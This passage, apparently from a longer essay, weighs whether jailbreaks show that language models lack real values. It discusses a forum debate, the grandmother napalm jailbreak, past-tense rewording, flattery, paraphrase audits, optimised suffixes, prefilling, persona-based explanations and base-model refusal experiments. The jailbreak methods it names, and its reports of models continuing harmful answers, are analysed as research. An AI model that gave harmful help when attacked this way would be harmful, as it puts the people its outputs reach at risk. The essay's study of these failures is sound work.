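*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, an online forum post, argues that jailbreaks show models have not learned the rule against helping people cause serious harm. The rule is simple, common in human writing and heavily reinforced in training, so the post argues that capable models should have learned it if they naturally picked up human values. Instead, they seem to have learned narrower rules that happened to give the right answers during training.

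One commenter objects that good people can be tricked into terrible acts. In the novel *Ender's Game*, a boy destroys an alien planet while believing he is playing a simulation, so the act doesn't show that he approves of killing. Another commenter applies this to a well-known jailbreak in which a user claims that their late grandmother used to recite a recipe for napalm at bedtime. If the story were true, the user would already know the recipe, and repeating it might do little harm. On this reading, the model's moral judgement is sound, and its mistake is accepting the user's story as true.

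This excuse works only if the model answered because of a false belief that, if true, would have justified the answer. A third commenter points out that a person who is talked into murder while knowing it is wrong has no such excuse. Many jailbreaks are more like that case. Putting a request in the past tense doesn't tell the model anything false, and neither does praise. Zhao, Huang and colleagues' detector still picked up the harm signal in most of the persuasive requests that Qwen2 answered.

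Rewording a jailbreak can also test whether it works by persuading the model of a false story. If it does, the same story in different words should work about as well. One of the commenters says that paraphrasing a carefully tuned jailbreak makes it much less effective, which would suggest that the exact wording matters more than the story. But in Pratap and colleagues' audit, paraphrasing public jailbreak prompts didn't lower their success rate. Those prompts may depend on their stories more than finely tuned ones do.

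Researchers could also test the deception defence directly. A model with good values and false beliefs should stop helping once it learns the truth. An experimenter could let it begin an answer, reveal that the story was invented, and see whether it refuses to continue. If it finishes writing the instructions anyway, the false belief doesn't explain why it continued.

### Does one failure cancel a reliable disposition?

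An honest person who lies once under torture is still honest. Similarly, a model that refuses almost every harmful request is still disposed to refuse them, even if someone who searches hard for the rare inputs that make it comply finds a string of gibberish that works.

Some people argue that inputs that jailbreak a model must always exist. In the discussion of the jailbreaking post, one commenter cited a theorem as proof that, for any behaviour a model is capable of, some prompt makes that behaviour almost certain. The commenter then reread the paper and withdrew the claim. Another replied that the existence of a successful input proves little, since every encrypted file can be opened with the correct password, and that what matters is how hard the input is to find.

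By that standard, failures on ordinary inputs are the strongest evidence against the value hypothesis. We can learn little about how a model would treat the people it normally talks to from a suffix that takes a program thousands of steps to find. The large effect of ordinary rewordings in Angell and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence.

Safety requires more than having values, because even a very rare failure can do great harm. A jailbreak can therefore be a serious safety failure and still be poor evidence about the model's values.

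### Which character is speaking?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a language model as more like an author who can write many characters than like the single agent assumed in the arguments so far. Later training refines one of these characters, called the Assistant. On this view, it makes sense to ask about the Assistant's values, but not necessarily about the values of the model that writes it.

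If the Assistant is a character the model writes, role play gets the model to write a different character instead, while a false story deceives the Assistant without replacing it. When the opening of a reply is prefilled, the most consistent continuation is one in which the Assistant goes on to help. Marks and colleagues suggest that optimised suffixes disrupt the model's writing, somewhat as getting a novelist drunk might make a character act strangely.

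One commenter on the jailbreaking post concludes that asking whether a language model is aligned is like asking whether the human race is left-handed. The post's author replies that what matters is whether the whole system is safe. Developers would need to give the Assistant good values and also make sure users can't replace it. That is the right standard for safety, but distinguishing the Assistant from the whole system still helps to locate the fault, because an Assistant with bad values would need different training from a good Assistant that is easy to replace.

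This view risks explaining any failure after the fact, as the work of a new character, a deceived one or a badly written one. It needs an independent way to tell which character the model is playing. Marks and colleagues describe work by Lu and colleagues, who found a direction in models' activations that runs from the Assistant towards other characters. If a jailbreak replaces the Assistant, the activations should move away from the Assistant's end. If they stay near that end while the model gives harmful help, the Assistant has probably complied.

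Some evidence also suggests that the Assistant is more than one character among many. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin toss would decide between a harmless task and a seriously harmful one. The model had to continue the user's text by writing the result of the toss. In one example, it gave an 88% probability to the side that led to the harmless task and 1% to the other. The same preference appeared across 50 versions of the test, while the base model gave the two sides nearly equal probability.

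In another test, they gave the model the start of a document with instructions for producing anthrax, with no user or assistant in it. The model always changed the subject. The Assistant wasn't speaking in either case, so training on the Assistant's answers had affected how the model wrote other text. The second result is also evidence against the idea that refusal is only a habit of opening an answer in a certain way, because the harmful text had already begun when the model started writing. But this test covered only one extreme subject, and developers may have trained the model especially hard on it.

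Asvin G. and Lindsey told Llama 3.1 70B to write as various characters and then to read the results as various characters. Entropy was lowest, meaning the model was most certain, when the default Assistant read its own text. This suggests that later training ties the model more closely to the Assistant than to other characters, though greater certainty isn't the same as a value.

### Refusals before safety training

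Base models refuse some harmful requests without safety training, which suggests that safety training isn't the only source of refusal. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and to chat models built on them. The base models refused 48% on average and the chat models 90%. Both refused only about 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

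In two of the base models, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, refusal depended on the same direction as in the chat versions. Adding that direction made the base models refuse over 88% of the harmful requests, and removing it almost eliminated their refusals. Safety training apparently strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

That mechanism may not have come from ordinary human writing. Recent training data can include ChatGPT's refusals, and developers often filter that data or add text written by other models. Kissane and colleagues therefore also tested LLaMA 1 7B, whose web data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, but its refusals were short and blunt, and removing the refusal direction didn't stop them. With some steering, it refused by saying it didn't understand or wasn't able to help, rather than by raising a moral objection.

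These results also weaken the evidence from *LIMA*. Zhou and colleagues started from a larger LLaMA model. If that model would already have refused about half the malicious prompts, the 13 safety examples may have taught it very little. This comparison is rough because the prompts and scoring differed.

Refusal in base models fits the many-characters view well. In the discussion below the post, one participant reported that an older base model, Pythia 12B, refused 13% of harmful requests in a bare dialogue and all of them after an introduction describing a helpful, polite assistant, although in many of these refusals the model again said it was unable to help. Another participant remarked that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a henchman than from an assistant. Refusal may begin as a prediction about how a certain kind of character behaves, so a refusal alone can't show that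 the model holds a value. The prediction could still become a value, since people also learn many of their values by imitation.

### Where the views part

The views differ most clearly over a model that recognises harm but still continues a harmful answer that someone else began (prefilling). The table gives each view's explanation and a result that would count against it. Millière doesn't discuss prefilling, so the explanation in his row extends his argument.

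| View | Why the model continues | What would count against the view |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal is an output pattern | It learned how to begin a refusal and little else | Refusal that survives new wordings and harmful openings, without training on either |
| Models can't deliberate about norms | Nothing weighs the harm against the pull to continue | A model that resolves unfamiliar conflicts well and acts on its conclusions |
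| The model has values, but someone forced or deceived it | The attacker's words or lies are to blame | Continued help after the model learns the truth, or long after the forced words end |
| The model writes many characters | The text now implies an Assistant who helps | Harmful help while the activations still indicate the usual Assistant |

The same model could fit different rows under different attacks. It might resist flattery but believe a false emergency, and continue a reply whose opening words an attacker had forced. Such a model would respond to reasons better than it corrects itself, and a yes-or-no answer about whether it has values would leave out that difference.
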